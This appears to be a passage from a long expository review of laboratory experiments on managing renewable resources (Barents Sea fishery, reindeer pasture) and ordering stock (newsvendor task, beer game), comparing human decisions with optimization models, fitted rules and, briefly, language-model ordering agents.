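All four groups faced the same 16 sequences of random events, so Brekke and Moxnes could compute what each student would have earned by following the optimization advice exactly. Those earnings would have averaged 17.2 billion kroner. The table shows how much more or less than this the students earned, in billions of kroner, with eight students in each cell.

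| Tools available | Low starting stocks | High starting stocks |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.6 | −2.3 |
| Optimization advice | +1.9 | +2.4 |
| Forecasts | +4.3 | +0.1 |
| Both | +4.7 | +2.9 |

Students without any tools earned more than the advice would yield when starting stocks were low, and less when they were high. In the text, Brekke and Moxnes put these differences at about 1.9 billion and 2.1 billion kroner, respectively. The figures differ slightly from the table because they come from a regression on all 64 students that leaves out statistically insignificant effects. By either calculation, each difference is roughly a tenth of the earnings from the advice. The two nearly cancel, so across both starting conditions the unaided students' earnings were only about 2 percent lower than those from the advice.

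### The starting stock as a target

Brekke and Moxnes suspect that the result depended so much on the starting stocks because the students tried to keep the stocks roughly constant. The low starting stock of cod, the more valuable species, happened to be close to the model's target, so a student who preserved it followed nearly the same policy as the model. The high starting stock was 60 to 80 percent above the target, so a student who preserved it gave up the profit from fishing it down.

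The records of the game support this explanation. A good policy would have eliminated the effect of the starting stock within ten years. But students who began with a lot of cod still had significantly more than those who began with little after 10 to 15 years, and even after 20 to 25. Psychologists call this anchoring, when people start from a number they happen to have seen and adjust it too little. Students with the optimization advice kept significantly less cod, which explains why the advice helped mainly when starting stocks were high. The forecasts had no such effect on the cod stock. The starting level had no lasting effect on capelin, whose numbers fluctuate more.

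The students were asked afterwards to what extent they had tried to hold the stocks at their initial level, and their average answer was only 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. They may have anchored on the starting stock without fully intending to. Brekke and Moxnes suggest that something similar may have happened in the real Barents Sea. Biologists and economists had recommended much lighter fishing of cod, but the relationship between stock and catch changed little when quotas came into force in the early 1980s.

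### What the optimization model left out

Anchoring explains how the students could match the advice but not how they beat it. For that, Brekke and Moxnes point to the model's omissions. It lumped fish of all ages together and gave no weight to unemployment, which counted toward the students' score. Students who received the advice learned about these simplifications from the instructions, and all students knew how the score worked.

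Unemployment can hardly have been the main reason, however. Keeping both fleets in port for the entire game would have cost 100 million kroner a year, or 2.5 billion in total before discounting. Unemployment under any sensible policy would have cost far less.

A more important omission may have been survey error. The model treated each stock estimate as exact and assigned every ton above the target to the quota. If a survey overstated the cod by 300,000 tons, the recommended quota would rise by the full 300,000. Judging by the rules that Brekke and Moxnes fitted to the students' quotas, the average student would have raised it by only about 70,000 tons in the first year. Students put some weight on last year's quota and otherwise took about a third of each additional ton. Hardly anyone closed a fishery when the stock was below the target. These seemingly timid habits are a reasonable policy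 when surveys are poor, as Sethi and colleagues' calculations also suggest.

Brekke and Moxnes tested this idea with their own rule, which set the cod quota at 20 percent of the estimated stock and the capelin quota at half of any stock above 3 million tons. They describe the rule as a first, somewhat random attempt, yet it earned 30 percent more on average than the optimization advice. So the model had the wrong kind of policy for this fishery, and better parameter estimates would not have fixed that.

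How well the unaided students appear to have done depends heavily on the standard. Their quotas nearly matched the fitted model, scoring about 98 percent against it, but fell well short of the improved rule, at about 75 percent. They would have scored lower still against the true optimum.

### What the tools added

Access to one or both tools raised scores by 18 percent on average, according to the 1998 paper. In the later report, the increase was 11 to 12 percent for each tool and 23 percent for the two together. These figures are compatible because the 18 percent is an average over students with one tool and students with both.

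The optimization advice helped because it told students how much cod to leave. It is less clear why the forecasts helped. In 1998, Brekke and Moxnes suspected that the reason was age structure, since a catch does more damage to a young stock's future than to an old one's. By 2000 they doubted this, because the fishing gear in the game caught a fixed mix of ages, so students had little use for information about age. The forecasts also slightly reduced unemployment costs, but this accounted for only about a ninth of their benefit.

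Students who had only the optimization advice did not follow it closely, and they earned about 2 billion kroner more than they would have by following it exactly. This is direct evidence that people can improve a model's recommendations, which Holden and Ellner's game could not provide. However, the students had a written list of what the model left out, an advantage few managers have. They also corrected only part of the problem, since no group with a single tool gained as much on average as Brekke and Moxnes's improvised rule.

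The students overvalued the tools. When Brekke and Moxnes asked how much they would pay to have the tools in another game, those who had used at least one offered twice the actual benefit on average, and those who had used neither offered three times as much.

The measured benefits may also be larger than managers would see in practice. Brekke and Moxnes knew the true system before they built the tools and had error-free data from it. Real managers face lobbying and competing advice, and may trust models less than economics students do. But they would have more than one afternoon to learn to use a tool.

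### The overgrazed pasture

Keeping a stock at its starting level does little harm if that level is reasonable, but it is ruinous when the resource is already in crisis, as the pasture was at the start of Moxnes's reindeer experiments. *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource* (1996) describes the first of these experiments, in which 48 people set reindeer quotas for West-Finnmark in northern Norway over 12 simulated years. Previous overgrazing had badly depleted the lichen, a slow-growing plant-like organism that reindeer eat in winter. As in the fishery experiment, each participant managed the resource without competitors.

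All 48 participants kept too many reindeer. On average, they earned 342 million kroner, or 29 percent of what the best policy would have brought, and half of them earned less than 10 percent. The best one came within 7 percent of the optimum.

Moxnes later used a simpler version in which the participant owns one pasture, measurements are exact and chance plays no part. A thousand reindeer eat 4 mm of lichen a year. The participant sees 15 years of records from a previous owner, who steadily enlarged the herd. The last column below does not appear on the screen, but anyone can work it out by adding the amount the reindeer ate to the change in the lichen.

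| Year | Lichen (mm) | Herd | Eaten (mm) | Lichen a year later (mm) | Growth (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 1,150 | 4.6 | 48.2 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 42.1 | 1,400 | 5.6 | 40.7 | 4.2 |
| 11 | 32.9 | 1,700 | 6.8 | 31.1 | 5.0 |
| 14 | 26.9 | 1,850 | 7.4 | 24.4 | 4.9 |

The lichen grows fastest when it is 30 mm thick, adding 5 mm a year, which is enough to feed 1,250 reindeer. The participant takes over with 24.4 mm of lichen and 1,850 reindeer. The best policy is to keep no reindeer in the first year, which lets the lichen recover to about 29 mm. The herd should then be 1,056 in the second year and 1,250 from the third year on. This follows the same logic as closing a fishery until the stock is back at its target.

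Most people choose something very different. The amount of lichen changes by the difference between growth and grazing, but Moxnes attributes people's choices to static mental models, in which the size of the herd directly determines the amount of lichen. Under such a model, a constant herd keeps the lichen constant, and a smaller herd brings more lichen at once. An owner who cuts the herd from 1,850 to 1,400 still loses lichen, because the animals eat 5.6 mm and only about 4.8 mm grows. Someone with a static model may conclude that the cut was useless. An owner who keeps 1,800 animals does worse, because growth slows as the lichen gets thinner. If one extends the growth curve from the table, that herd eats the last of the lichen in the seventh year.

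In this version of the task, it is reasonably fair to compare people with a fully informed optimum, because the records contain no noise and cover both sides of the growth curve's peak. An analyst could have fitted the curve almost perfectly before the first decision. Moxnes, in *Are advice adhered to?* (2009), notes that the data are sufficient for this but few participants, if any, do the calculation.

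In *Beyond Misperception*, Schaffernicht, López–Astorga and colleagues (2021) worked out three other simple pasture policies that a newcomer might derive from similar instructions, and simulated them without human players. Each policy performed poorly in at least one respect. The problems included results that depended on the starting conditions, badly chosen goals, and herds that swung up and down because the policy ignored delay.

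### Better information about growth

In the first reindeer experiment, half the participants received exact figures for how fast lichen regrows at each level. They earned an average of 509 million kroner, nearly three times the others' 175 million but only 43 percent of the optimum. Moxnes found that even these participants mostly reacted to recent changes, reducing the herd about a year and a half after the lichen shrank. They seem to have used the regrowth figures to adjust this habit rather than to calculate the right quota.

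Moxnes also gave some participants a detailed explanation of how lichen accumulates. It had no significant effect, and one combination of extra information made results worse, perhaps because there was too much to absorb. An interactive description may work better. *Simulation-enhanced descriptions of dynamic problems* reports a replication of the simpler pasture task in which participants used a program to explore how growth depends on the amount of lichen, and their misperceptions were smaller from the first attempt. Poor understanding of the task may also affect how people manage other resources. In *Social Dilemmas are Only Part of the Story to Explain Overharvesting*, most people who harvested a simulated resource alone remained far from the best strategy, and their performance was related to how well they understood the instructions.

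### Good and misleading advice

Real managers usually get advice as well as data, and some of the advice is wrong. Moxnes therefore gave 134 military personnel and students two conflicting recommendations for the pasture. One adviser told them to keep 1,800 animals for the first few years and see what happened. The other told them to remove the whole herd for a year and then increase it gradually, which was the best policy. Nobody told the participants which adviser was right.

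Moxnes worded the good advice in two ways. Some participants read a "systems analyst's" explanation that grazing had exceeded growth in every past year and had to fall below it. Others read an "activist's" attack on the greed of the previous owner, with no analysis of the pasture. Moxnes compared both groups with 33 students who had done the task without advice.

| Advice | Average herd in the first year | Average lichen in year 10 (mm) |
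|---|---|---|
| None | 1,701 | 12 |
| Misleading, and good advice from an analyst | 1,450 | 19 |
| Misleading, and good advice from an activist | 1,240 | 25 |
| Best policy | 0 | 30 |

Both sets of advice improved results, but only 8 percent of the participants removed the herd as the good adviser recommended. Moxnes estimates that 56 percent were unaffected by the advice. Even with the activist's version, the average first-year herd ate slightly more lichen than would grow, so the pasture could not recover that year. The same proportion of people had destroyed all their lichen by year 10 with and without advice.

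The activist did better than the analyst, even though the analyst gave reasons. The analyst's argument requires the reader to think about growth and grazing separately, which most people find difficult. Students who had spent 9 to 15 hours learning to do this benefited significantly more from the analyst's argument than the military group did. The activist's story may also have helped, since the participants were new owners and could accept that the previous owner was to blame. A manager who had caused the overgrazing might have reacted differently.

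Everyone who received good advice in that experiment also received misleading advice, so it could not isolate the effect of good advice. *Challenges for sustainability* (2023) reports a later experiment that tested this effect. It describes people's usual approach as a "wait and see" heuristic, in which they change nothing until the results show that they need to. The approach takes little effort and, as *Democracies must deal with misleading advice regarding complex problems* notes, works well in everyday life. It fails on a pasture because the lichen is already growing more slowly by the time the damage is obvious. In the experiment, good advice counteracted the heuristic and made management more sustainable. Most of the improvement disappeared when participants also received misleading advice in favor of waiting.

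Likewise, when a fitted model only recommends an action, even excellent advice may have little effect if it looks drastic and a more comfortable recommendation is available.

### Harvesting with less information

In *An Experimental Analysis of Optimal Renewable Resource Management*, Hey, Neugebauer and Sadrieh (2009) varied what participants knew about the resource and worked out how well a sensible rule could do with the same information. This let them estimate how much of people's shortfall from the optimum came from missing information.

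Their 121 participants, in Italy and the Netherlands, each made up to 100 harvests from a stock that began at its natural maximum of 1,000 units. The instructions did not mention fish, in case anyone felt sorry for them. If z units remained after a harvest, they grew by

1.5 · z · (1 − z/1000)

There was no process noise or discounting. Growth is greatest at 500 units, so the best plan is to take 500 units on the first turn, 375 on each turn after that, and everything left on the last turn, for a total of 38,125 units.

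Some participants could use an on-screen calculator that showed the growth after any harvest they considered. Some saw the exact stock, while others saw a figure up to 25 percent too high or too low. The table gives average yields as a percentage of the 38,125 units.

| Information | Participants | Rule with similar information |
|---|---|---|
| Growth and exact stock | 87.4% | 100% |
| Growth and inexact stock | 72.7% | 99.7% |
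| Exact stock only | 66.0% | 98.6% |
| Inexact stock only | 39.8% | 85.4% |

The rule for people who knew the stock but not its growth is to leave 10 percent less after each harvest for as long as growth increases. When growth drops, the rule is to return to the previous level and continue with steps half as large. This simple form of active experimentation comes within 10 units of the best stock after nine turns. For people who knew the growth function but not the exact stock, the rule is to use past harvests and readings to narrow down the size of the stock.

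In all four groups, missing information explains only a small part of the shortfall. With neither kind of information, the rule fell about 15 percentage points short of the possible yield, while the participants fell 60 points short. The comparison somewhat favors the rules, because Hey and colleagues designed them knowing that growth has a single peak, and nobody told the participants this. That advantage cannot explain the gap in the best-informed group, whose members could look up the growth for any harvest and still lost an eighth of the possible yield. Yields also varied widely between people, from 2 to 85 percent in the group with the least information, where the best participant did as well as the rule.

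Almost half the participants alternated between large harvests and periods of recovery. This wastes growth here, though it can make sense in some fisheries. Someone who skips one harvest and then takes the stock back down to 500 gets 539 units over two turns, while two steady harvests bring 750. Another third kept either the stock or the harvest constant, which works well if the level is right.

In the group with the least information, half the participants took almost nothing and left the stock near 1,000 units, where it barely grows. Hey and colleagues suspect that these participants believed a larger stock always grows faster. Anchoring on the starting stock would produce much the same behavior, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations because every game began at 1,000 units. Anchoring alone does not explain why people with more information moved away from that level,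 or why the owners in Moxnes's fishery, who also started with an unfished stock, ended up with a stock below the optimum.

Better knowledge of growth also led some participants to wipe out the resource. Of the 35 who knew the growth function but saw inexact stock figures, three did so within their first 19 harvests. In each case, the last harvest was slightly smaller than the stock shown on the screen but larger than the actual stock.

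## Laboratory experiments on ordering stock under uncertain demand

People in the harvesting experiments had to work out how the resource grows, whereas participants in the newsvendor task know the price, the cost and the probability of every level of demand. They could compute the best order before their first decision, but few of them choose it.

### The newsvendor rule

A newsvendor buys papers in the morning, sells them during the day and throws away the rest. Each paper costs c and sells for p, and customers who arrive after the last copy is gone leave without buying. One more paper always adds c to the vendor's costs, but it adds p to the revenue only if enough customers come. Let F(q) be the probability that demand is no higher than q. The extra paper then sells with probability 1 − F(q), and buying it pays as long as p·(1 − F(q)) exceeds c. At the best order the two are equal, which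 gives

F(q*) = (p − c)/p

The vendor should order the quantity that meets all demand with probability (p − c)/p, where p is the selling price and c is the unit cost. In *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution*, Schweitzer and Cachon (2000) set the price at 12 francs, an experimental currency, and made every demand from 1 to 300 equally likely. If a unit costs 3 francs, the probability is 9/12, or 75 percent, and the best order is 225. If it costs 9 francs, the probability is 25 percent and the best order is 75. Average demand is about 150 in both cases.

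The table shows the expected profit per round, in francs, for several orders.

| Order | Profit at cost 3 | Profit at cost 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 564 | 114 |
| 134 | 850 | 46 |
| 150 | 903 | 3 |
| 177 | 970 | −92 |
| 225 | 1,017 | −333 |

Someone who always orders the average demand does fairly well with the cheap product and earns almost nothing with the expensive one.

### Orders drawn toward average demand

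Schweitzer and Cachon analyzed the orders of 33 MBA students at Duke University, who each ordered 15 times at each cost. A program displayed the possible profits and their probabilities for any quantity the students wanted to test. After each order, the students saw the demand and their profit.

On average, the students ordered 177 units of the cheap product and 134 of the expensive one. Both averages lie between the best order and average demand, a pattern researchers call the pull to the center. According to the table above, a student who placed these average orders would lose about 5 percent of the possible profit on the cheap product and 60 percent on the expensive one. (Schweitzer and Cachon give nearly the same percentages, although the profits they print are a third lower throughout.) The students' actual losses must have been larger, because individual orders were scattered around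 the averages and the worst orders cost far more than the best ones gain.

Several explanations fail because they predict errors in only one direction. People who dislike risk would order too little of both products, and people who hate running out would order too much of both. Another explanation was prospect theory, which holds that people avoid risk when they stand to gain but take risks to avoid losses. Schweitzer and Cachon tested it with 44 other students, who had all taken a class on the newsvendor problem the year before. For some of them, demand lay between 901 and 1,200, so no reasonable order could lose money. Those students still ordered an average of 1,093 units when 1,125 was best, and 1,022 when 975 was best.

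Two possible explanations remained. People may start from average demand and adjust too little, much as the students in Brekke and Moxnes's game seem to have anchored on the starting stock of cod. Or they may dislike ordering more or less than the actual demand, and an order near the middle of the demand range keeps the typical error small.

The finding is unusually well supported. In *Replication Report for “Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem”*, Davis, Flicker and colleagues (2023) repeated the first experiment with 40 students at each of two universities. Average orders at the two universities were 196 and 178 for the cheap product and 131 and 135 for the expensive one. In *A Meta‐Analysis of Newsvendor Experiments*, Zhang and Siemsen (2019) confirmed the pattern across 24 papers. Brokesova, Deck and Peliova (2022) found the equivalent error in a pricing game with the same mathematics,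 so the error does not depend on the task being framed as an inventory problem.

### Experienced buyers

In *Managers and Students as Newsvendors*, Bolton, Ockenfels and Thonemann (2012) gave the task to experienced procurement managers. The managers showed broadly the same bias as students and made no better use of information or task training. Managers with more education or a higher position did better. As in Moxnes's fishery experiment, people who worked in the industry still made the error.

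The working paper of the same title, Bolton, Ockenfels and Thonemann (2008), contains a result more favorable to managers. Their experience seemed most valuable when they had only past demand figures. Once participants also received the information needed to compute the best order, students caught up, and students who had taken operations courses outperformed the managers. Real buyers usually have sales records but don't know the distribution of demand, so the condition with only past figures is closer to their job. However, the abstract of the published article no longer includes this finding, which is a reason not to give it much weight.

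### Hundreds of rounds

Schweitzer and Cachon's students did not improve over their 30 rounds. In *Experience Minimizes the Pull-to-Center Effect in Newsvendor Decisions*, Brokesova, Deck and Peliova (2025) suspected that people need far more experience than that. Their participants chose an order, watched a new result arrive every few seconds, and could change the order at any time. According to *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right*, an article from Deck's college, the Culverhouse College of Business, participants saw hundreds of outcomes and were paid according to their profits. The pull to the center shrank substantially or disappeared, and what they learned could carry over to the ordinary, slower task.

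So many rounds might be necessary because the profit from a given order quantity varies widely from round to round. Suppose a seller of the cheap product orders 150 units for a while, then 225, and compares the average profits. The larger order earns 114 francs more per round on average, but the standard deviation of a single round's profit is about 580 francs at the smaller order and 890 at the larger one. The seller would need roughly 350 rounds at each quantity for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. The two trials would take more than 13 years for a shop that orders once a week and about 700 years for a fishery manager who makes one decision a year.

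Earlier attempts to provide more experience were much smaller. Bolton and Katok, in *Learning by Doing in the Newsvendor Problem* (2008), extended the task to 100 rounds, and the bias persisted. It also persisted when participants had to keep each order for ten rounds. By the same calculation, the average profit over ten rounds still has a standard error of 180 to 280 francs, which is too large to reveal a difference of 114 francs. Brokesova and colleagues found that repeated feedback on one order helped people more than the chance to try many orders, which makes sense if noise is the main obstacle.

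Yet a lack of feedback cannot explain where the error comes from. Schweitzer and Cachon's students placed biased orders in the first round, before they had received any feedback, averaging 178 units for the cheap product and 140 for the expensive one. The bias also survived when Bolton and Katok showed participants the profit from every option. Someone who sees what orders of 150 and 225 would each have earned from the same demand needs only about 50 rounds to tell which is better, because most of the random variation in profit affects both orders equally.

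People seem to begin with a bias, and ordinary experience is too noisy to correct it. The results of recent rounds can even strengthen it. *Newsvendor “Pull-to-Center” Effect* explains the pattern with a model of learning in which people give the latest rounds too much weight. Someone who correctly orders 225 units will find in three rounds out of four that demand was no higher than the order, and will be tempted to order less.

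Fast practice could help train buyers, but a firm has to know roughly how demand varies to program a realistic exercise. With that knowledge, a computer can calculate the order directly.

### When the rule has to estimate demand

The standard in these experiments is calculated from the true probabilities of demand, which no real firm knows. A fairer standard would be a fitted-model rule that uses the actual price and cost but estimates demand from past rounds.

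One simple version ranks all past demands and orders the one three quarters of the way up the list for the cheap product, or one quarter of the way up for the expensive one. With seven past demands, it orders the sixth smallest for the cheap product and the second smallest for the expensive one. Davis and colleagues read the approximate demands in the original experiment off its charts, so we can work out what this rule would have ordered. The last column gives the rule's expected loss per round compared with the best order, averaged over many random histories of the same length. For the students, it gives the loss from their average order.

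| Basis of the order | Order at cost 3 | Order at cost 9 | Loss per round (francs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 3 demands | 281 | 157 | 68 |
| First 7 demands | 275 | 80 | 38 |
| All 15 demands | 233 | 82 | 20 |
| Students' average | 177 | 134 | 47 and 68 |
| Known probabilities | 225 | 75 | 0 |

With three observations, the rule is worse than the students' average order for the cheap product and about equal to it for the expensive one. With seven, it is better for both, even though the students knew the exact range of demand and the rule is calculated without it. The rule's orders vary widely at first but become more accurate with each round, while the students' average order stayed the same.

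This calculation favors the rule in some respects, because demand never changes and the computer has data on all of it. A shop that records only its sales cannot tell how many more customers would have bought an item after it sold out, so its data depend on its own orders. However, Schweitzer and Cachon cite some evidence from business. In work by Fisher and Raman at a fashion manufacturer, an ordering algorithm based on the newsvendor problem raised profits by about 60 percent over the managers' unassisted decisions.

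*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used a fitted rule in an experiment with people. The task is harder than the newsvendor's because unsold goods remain in stock and orders may take time to arrive or never arrive. The rule starts with five past demands, adds each new one, and uses their mean and standard deviation to set a target stock level. It assumes that demand is stable and that deliveries arrive on schedule.

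Sixty-nine participants played three games based on real demand data. In one game, they saw the rule's recommendation and made the final decision. In another, a language model first revised the recommendation and explained its reasoning. In the third, the language model placed the orders, and participants could guide it every four periods. The scores are normalized profits.

| Who decided | Score |
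|---|---|
| Fitted rule alone | 0.376 |
| Person, advised by the rule | 0.466 |
| Language model, advised by the rule | 0.482 |
| Language model, with guidance from a person | 0.464 |
| Person, advised by the language model and the rule | 0.534 |

People improved on the fitted rule by almost a quarter, and on the combination of rule and language model by about a tenth. Baek and colleagues found that people stepped in when the language model had made a mistake, such as failing to detect a lost shipment. The rule's assumptions were wrong in these situations, so the participants had something to add. Because everyone in the experiment received advice, it provides good evidence that people can correct a misspecified rule, but no evidence on whether they would have outperformed the rule without advice.

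### Forecasts from people, orders from a computer

Another way to combine the two is to have the manager forecast demand and a computer calculate the order. Schweitzer and Cachon suggested this in 2000, because the bias they had found arises when people turn what they know about demand into an order. They also warned that managers who dislike the resulting orders might adjust their forecasts to get the quantity they want.

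Flicker's *Managerial Insight and “Optimal” Algorithms* (2025) develops a method for this division of labor, called FIND, for managers who have private information, such as knowing that a festival is coming to town. The manager forecasts demand as a single number, and FIND uses earlier forecasts to turn that number into a range of possible demands with probabilities.

Suppose, for example, that a manager predicts sales of 180 units, and that in three quarters of past weeks demand was at most 40 units above the manager's forecast. If the product costs 3 francs and sells for 12, the computer should order 220. Suppose also that demand was at least 50 units below the forecast in one quarter of the weeks. If the product costs 9 francs instead, the computer should order 130. The manager does not need to know the newsvendor rule. A habit of forecasting too high would also do little harm, because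 the computer can correct for it using the past errors.

In eight experiments, FIND outperformed every other ordering method that Flicker considered, over a broad range of conditions. In the last four, participants received their private information as images, colors and tones instead of numbers, which imitate the vague impressions that a manager may find hard to enter into a computer. FIND worked equally well with these signals. However, Flicker supplied them, whereas real managers may think they know something useful when they do not. Field experiments in retail can test whether this happens.

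### The beer game

A newsvendor starts every day with an empty stand, so a bad order affects only that day's profit. Most firms carry stock over from week to week and wait for deliveries, which makes their task much more like managing a fishery. The best-known experiment of this kind is the beer game. Sterman (1987) analyzed it in the working paper *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, which became a journal article in 1989.

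Four players run a beer supply chain as its retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week, every player ships beer down the chain and orders more from the player above, except the factory, which brews its own. Beer takes at least three or four weeks to arrive after an order. Players pay 50 cents a week for each case in stock and a dollar for each case they owe, and the team tries to keep its total costs low. The players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. The game lasts about 36 weeks.

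Sterman collected 48 games played by students and business executives and kept the 11 with reliable records. The average team spent $2,028, about ten times the benchmark of $204. The discarded games tended to be slightly more extreme, so the full group probably did a little worse.

Customers' weekly purchases rose only once, by four cases, but the players' orders rose and fell in large waves that grew along the chain. The factory's orders rose from four cases a week to an average peak of 32. The players first ran out of beer and later had far too much. Most blamed the customers for the waves their own orders had created. When Sterman asked them afterwards to draw what customers had bought, they drew a large rise followed by a fall.

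### Orders already placed

Sterman described the players' behavior with a simple formula:

order = expected demand + a · (target − stock − b · goods on order)

Here a is the fraction of a shortage that the player tries to correct each week, and b is the share of goods on order that the player takes into account. If the result is negative, the player orders nothing. Suppose a player is 12 cases short, tries to correct the whole shortage at once (a = 1), and waits four weeks for delivery. With b = 1, the player orders 12 extra cases once. With b = 0, the shortage looks just as large every week until the first delivery, so the player orders 12 extra cases four times and ends up with 36 too many.

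The average player's b was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players took more than two thirds of their outstanding orders into account. One factory manager ignored them and reordered about two thirds of the shortage every week. This player's orders reached 50 cases a week, and the factory later had 69 cases in stock when the distributor wanted only about five a week.

The error resembles the one in Moxnes's pasture experiment, where people also reacted to what they could see and neglected a change already under way. It has little to do with statistics, since a player can avoid it by keeping a list of outstanding orders. Even a computer with a poor forecast of demand would do that reliably.

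The tenfold gap is neither an upper nor a lower limit on what a practical rule could save. Sterman could not compute the true optimum, so he simulated the formula with many settings and kept those that cost least, which had a and b both equal to 1. The simulated players had no more information from week to week than the real ones, but Sterman chose their settings already knowing what customers would buy. A rule fitted during the game would have cost more than $204, but the true optimum might cost less.

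Players might also order too much because they do not know what customers will do, or because they distrust their teammates. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) tested the first explanation by telling all players how likely each level of customer demand was. The waves still occurred. A different task, in Sterman's *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (1989), provides evidence on the second because its participants had no teammates. Each of the 49 participants managed the industry that makes capital goods, such as machines, and could see everything about the system except future orders from outside the industry, which rose once by about a tenth. Their average score, which measured the mismatch between supply and demand, was 31 times the optimum, or about 23 times without one extreme player. For 27 of the 49, Sterman found no significant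 sign that they took goods on order into account.

Language models have also played the beer game. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared them with more than 100 students who had played under the same conditions. With the best model, a good prompt, shared data and limits on what the model could order, average costs were up to 80 percent lower than those of the student teams. But the same model could order very differently when it replayed the same demand, and these differences grew along the chain, so some games could be very expensive even when the average cost was low. Extra training on simulated supply chains and simple limits such as a fixed budget both made the results more consistent. According to *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026), language models, like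 people, fail to count all the goods on order.

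## Rules fitted to managers' own past decisions

Sterman's formula for the beer game described how people order stock, including their mistakes, but a formula of this kind can also be used to place the orders. An analyst collects a manager's past decisions and the information the manager had at the time, fits an equation that predicts the decisions, and then uses the equation in the manager's place. The fitted-model rules in earlier sections estimate how a stock grows or how demand varies, whereas this equation describes only how the manager decides. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) reviews the method, which psychologists named bootstrapping because forecasters seem to lift themselves by their own bootstraps.

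It may seem odd that a copy of a manager could do better than the original. Bowman (1963), in *Consistency and Optimality in Managerial Decision Making*, argued that it could, based on his research into how factories schedule production and employment. Suppose a factory manager decides every month how much to make after looking at the sales forecast and the stock in the warehouse. A regression, which finds the weights that best reproduce the past decisions, might give

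production = 100 + 0.9 · forecast − 0.3 · stock

With a forecast of 1,000 units and 400 in stock, this rule sets production at 880 units. If the manager once made 1,000 under the same conditions because a customer had complained that morning, the extra 120 units have little effect on the fitted weights.

Economists could already derive such an equation from a firm's costs. *A Linear Decision Rule for Production and Employment Scheduling* approximates the costs with a quadratic formula and calculates the best rule from it. More than twenty years later, *An Appraisal of the Empirical Performance of the Linear Decision Rule* noted that no company was reported to be using it, perhaps because it offered little gain over better inventory management alone. Bowman's method needs no cost formula to set the weights. He assumed that experienced managers already weigh the facts about right on average,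 and that they lose money mainly when they depart from their own habits.

### Bias and inconsistency

Suppose each decision equals the right action plus a steady bias b and a random inconsistency e, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of s. The expected squared error is

E[(b + e)²] = b² + 2b·E[e] + E[e²] = b² + s²

The middle term disappears because e averages zero. If a manager orders 3 units too many on average, and the orders scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 4, the expected squared error is 9 + 16 = 25. A rule that exactly reproduces the manager's average habit has no scatter, so its error is 9. If the manager instead ordered 4 units too many on average, with a standard deviation of 3, the rule would reduce the error only from 25 to 16.

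Near the best action, squared error is a reasonable measure of the loss, as it was for escapement in the fishery. Bowman pictured the costs as a dish, with the lowest cost at the bottom. A small, steady bias keeps the manager near the bottom, while erratic decisions land higher up the sides. Remus (1974), in *Utilization of an Executive Decision Game to Test Bowman's Managerial Coefficient Theory*, worked out that with quadratic costs, inconsistency adds more to cost than bias does only if the bias is smaller than one standard deviation of the inconsistency.

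The newsvendor game from the previous section has costs of this shape. An order that misses the best one by x units loses about 0.02·x² francs. For example, a student whose orders for the cheap product average 177 units, 48 below the best order, with a standard deviation of 40 (a figure chosen for illustration), would lose about 46 francs a round to bias and 32 to scatter. A rule fitted to this student's orders would remove the scatter but keep the bias, so it would save only the 32 francs. The newsvendor formula would save both amounts.

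The calculation also assumes that the analyst knows the manager's average habit exactly. With few past decisions, some of the scatter gets into the weights. This increases the rule's error by roughly s² times the number of weights, divided by the number of decisions. A rule with three weights fitted to 12 decisions would have an error of about 13 instead of 9, still much lower than the manager's 25.

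### Factories and simulated factories

Bowman's test cases included companies that made ice cream, chocolate, candy and paint. According to Armstrong, a rule fitted by regression to the managers' production and workforce decisions would have done better than those decisions in three of the four companies. These results were calculated afterwards, so they leave out any problems that might have arisen if a factory had used the rule.

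In a 1974 experiment by Moskowitz, which Armstrong also describes, 86 managers planned output and staffing in a simulated production problem. They planned one or three periods ahead, using sales forecasts whose errors ranged from low to high. The rules fitted to their decisions led to lower costs than the decisions themselves under all these conditions, and no manager did better than his own rule.

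In an experiment by Miller and Moskowitz with graduate students, the fitted rules sometimes beat even the calculated optimum. Remus explains that this can happen because the optimum comes from a simplified model of the process, and people may have learned to allow for something the model leaves out. The students in Brekke and Moxnes's fishery did better than the optimization advice for a similar reason.

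These production studies are the closest evidence to managing a fish stock, because the managers made repeated decisions over time. But a factory's costs rise fairly smoothly as its plan departs from the best one in either direction, while a fishery can collapse if the catch is set too high. A bias that adds little to a factory's costs can therefore do serious damage to a fishery.

### When the usual decision is wrong

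A rule fitted to bad decisions consistently repeats their mistakes. In one of the oldest examples, published by Hughes in 1917, experts rated 500 ears of corn, as people then did in spring to predict the size of the crop. Hughes's equation closely reproduced their ratings, but its results correlated only weakly with the actual yield. The equation put too much weight on the length of the ear, as the experts had, but it was still useful because it made this mistake visible.

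Remus tested Bowman's assumption that bias matters little, using a game in which teams of students ran competing firms for eight periods. Teams that finished lower were more erratic, but also more biased. The later article, *Testing Bowman's Managerial Coefficient Theory Using a Competitive Gaming Environment*, reports the same pattern. The game has no known best policy, so Remus had to measure bias against rules fitted to the players' own decisions, which is a weaker standard than a true optimum. Bias also shrank as play went on, so a rule fitted to a beginner's decisions would preserve bias that more experience would have reduced.

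In the resource experiments, bias was often the larger problem. All 48 participants in Moxnes's first reindeer experiment kept too many animals, and a rule fitted to any of them would have done the same. A rule fitted to a student in the herring experiment who took about half the stock every year would keep taking half. The student might have become alarmed and stopped fishing, but the rule would not include that response if the student had never stopped before.

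### Facts that the rule leaves out

A manager who seems inconsistent may be responding sensibly to something the analyst did not record. Kunreuther found both inconsistency and sensible adjustment at an electronics firm (*Extensions of Bowman's Theory on Managerial Decision-Making*, 1969). When the manager made his first production estimates, he knew little about future sales, and a rule based on his average behavior did considerably better than his actual plans. He later revised the plans using reliable information about sales of particular items, and those decisions were clearly better than the rule's.

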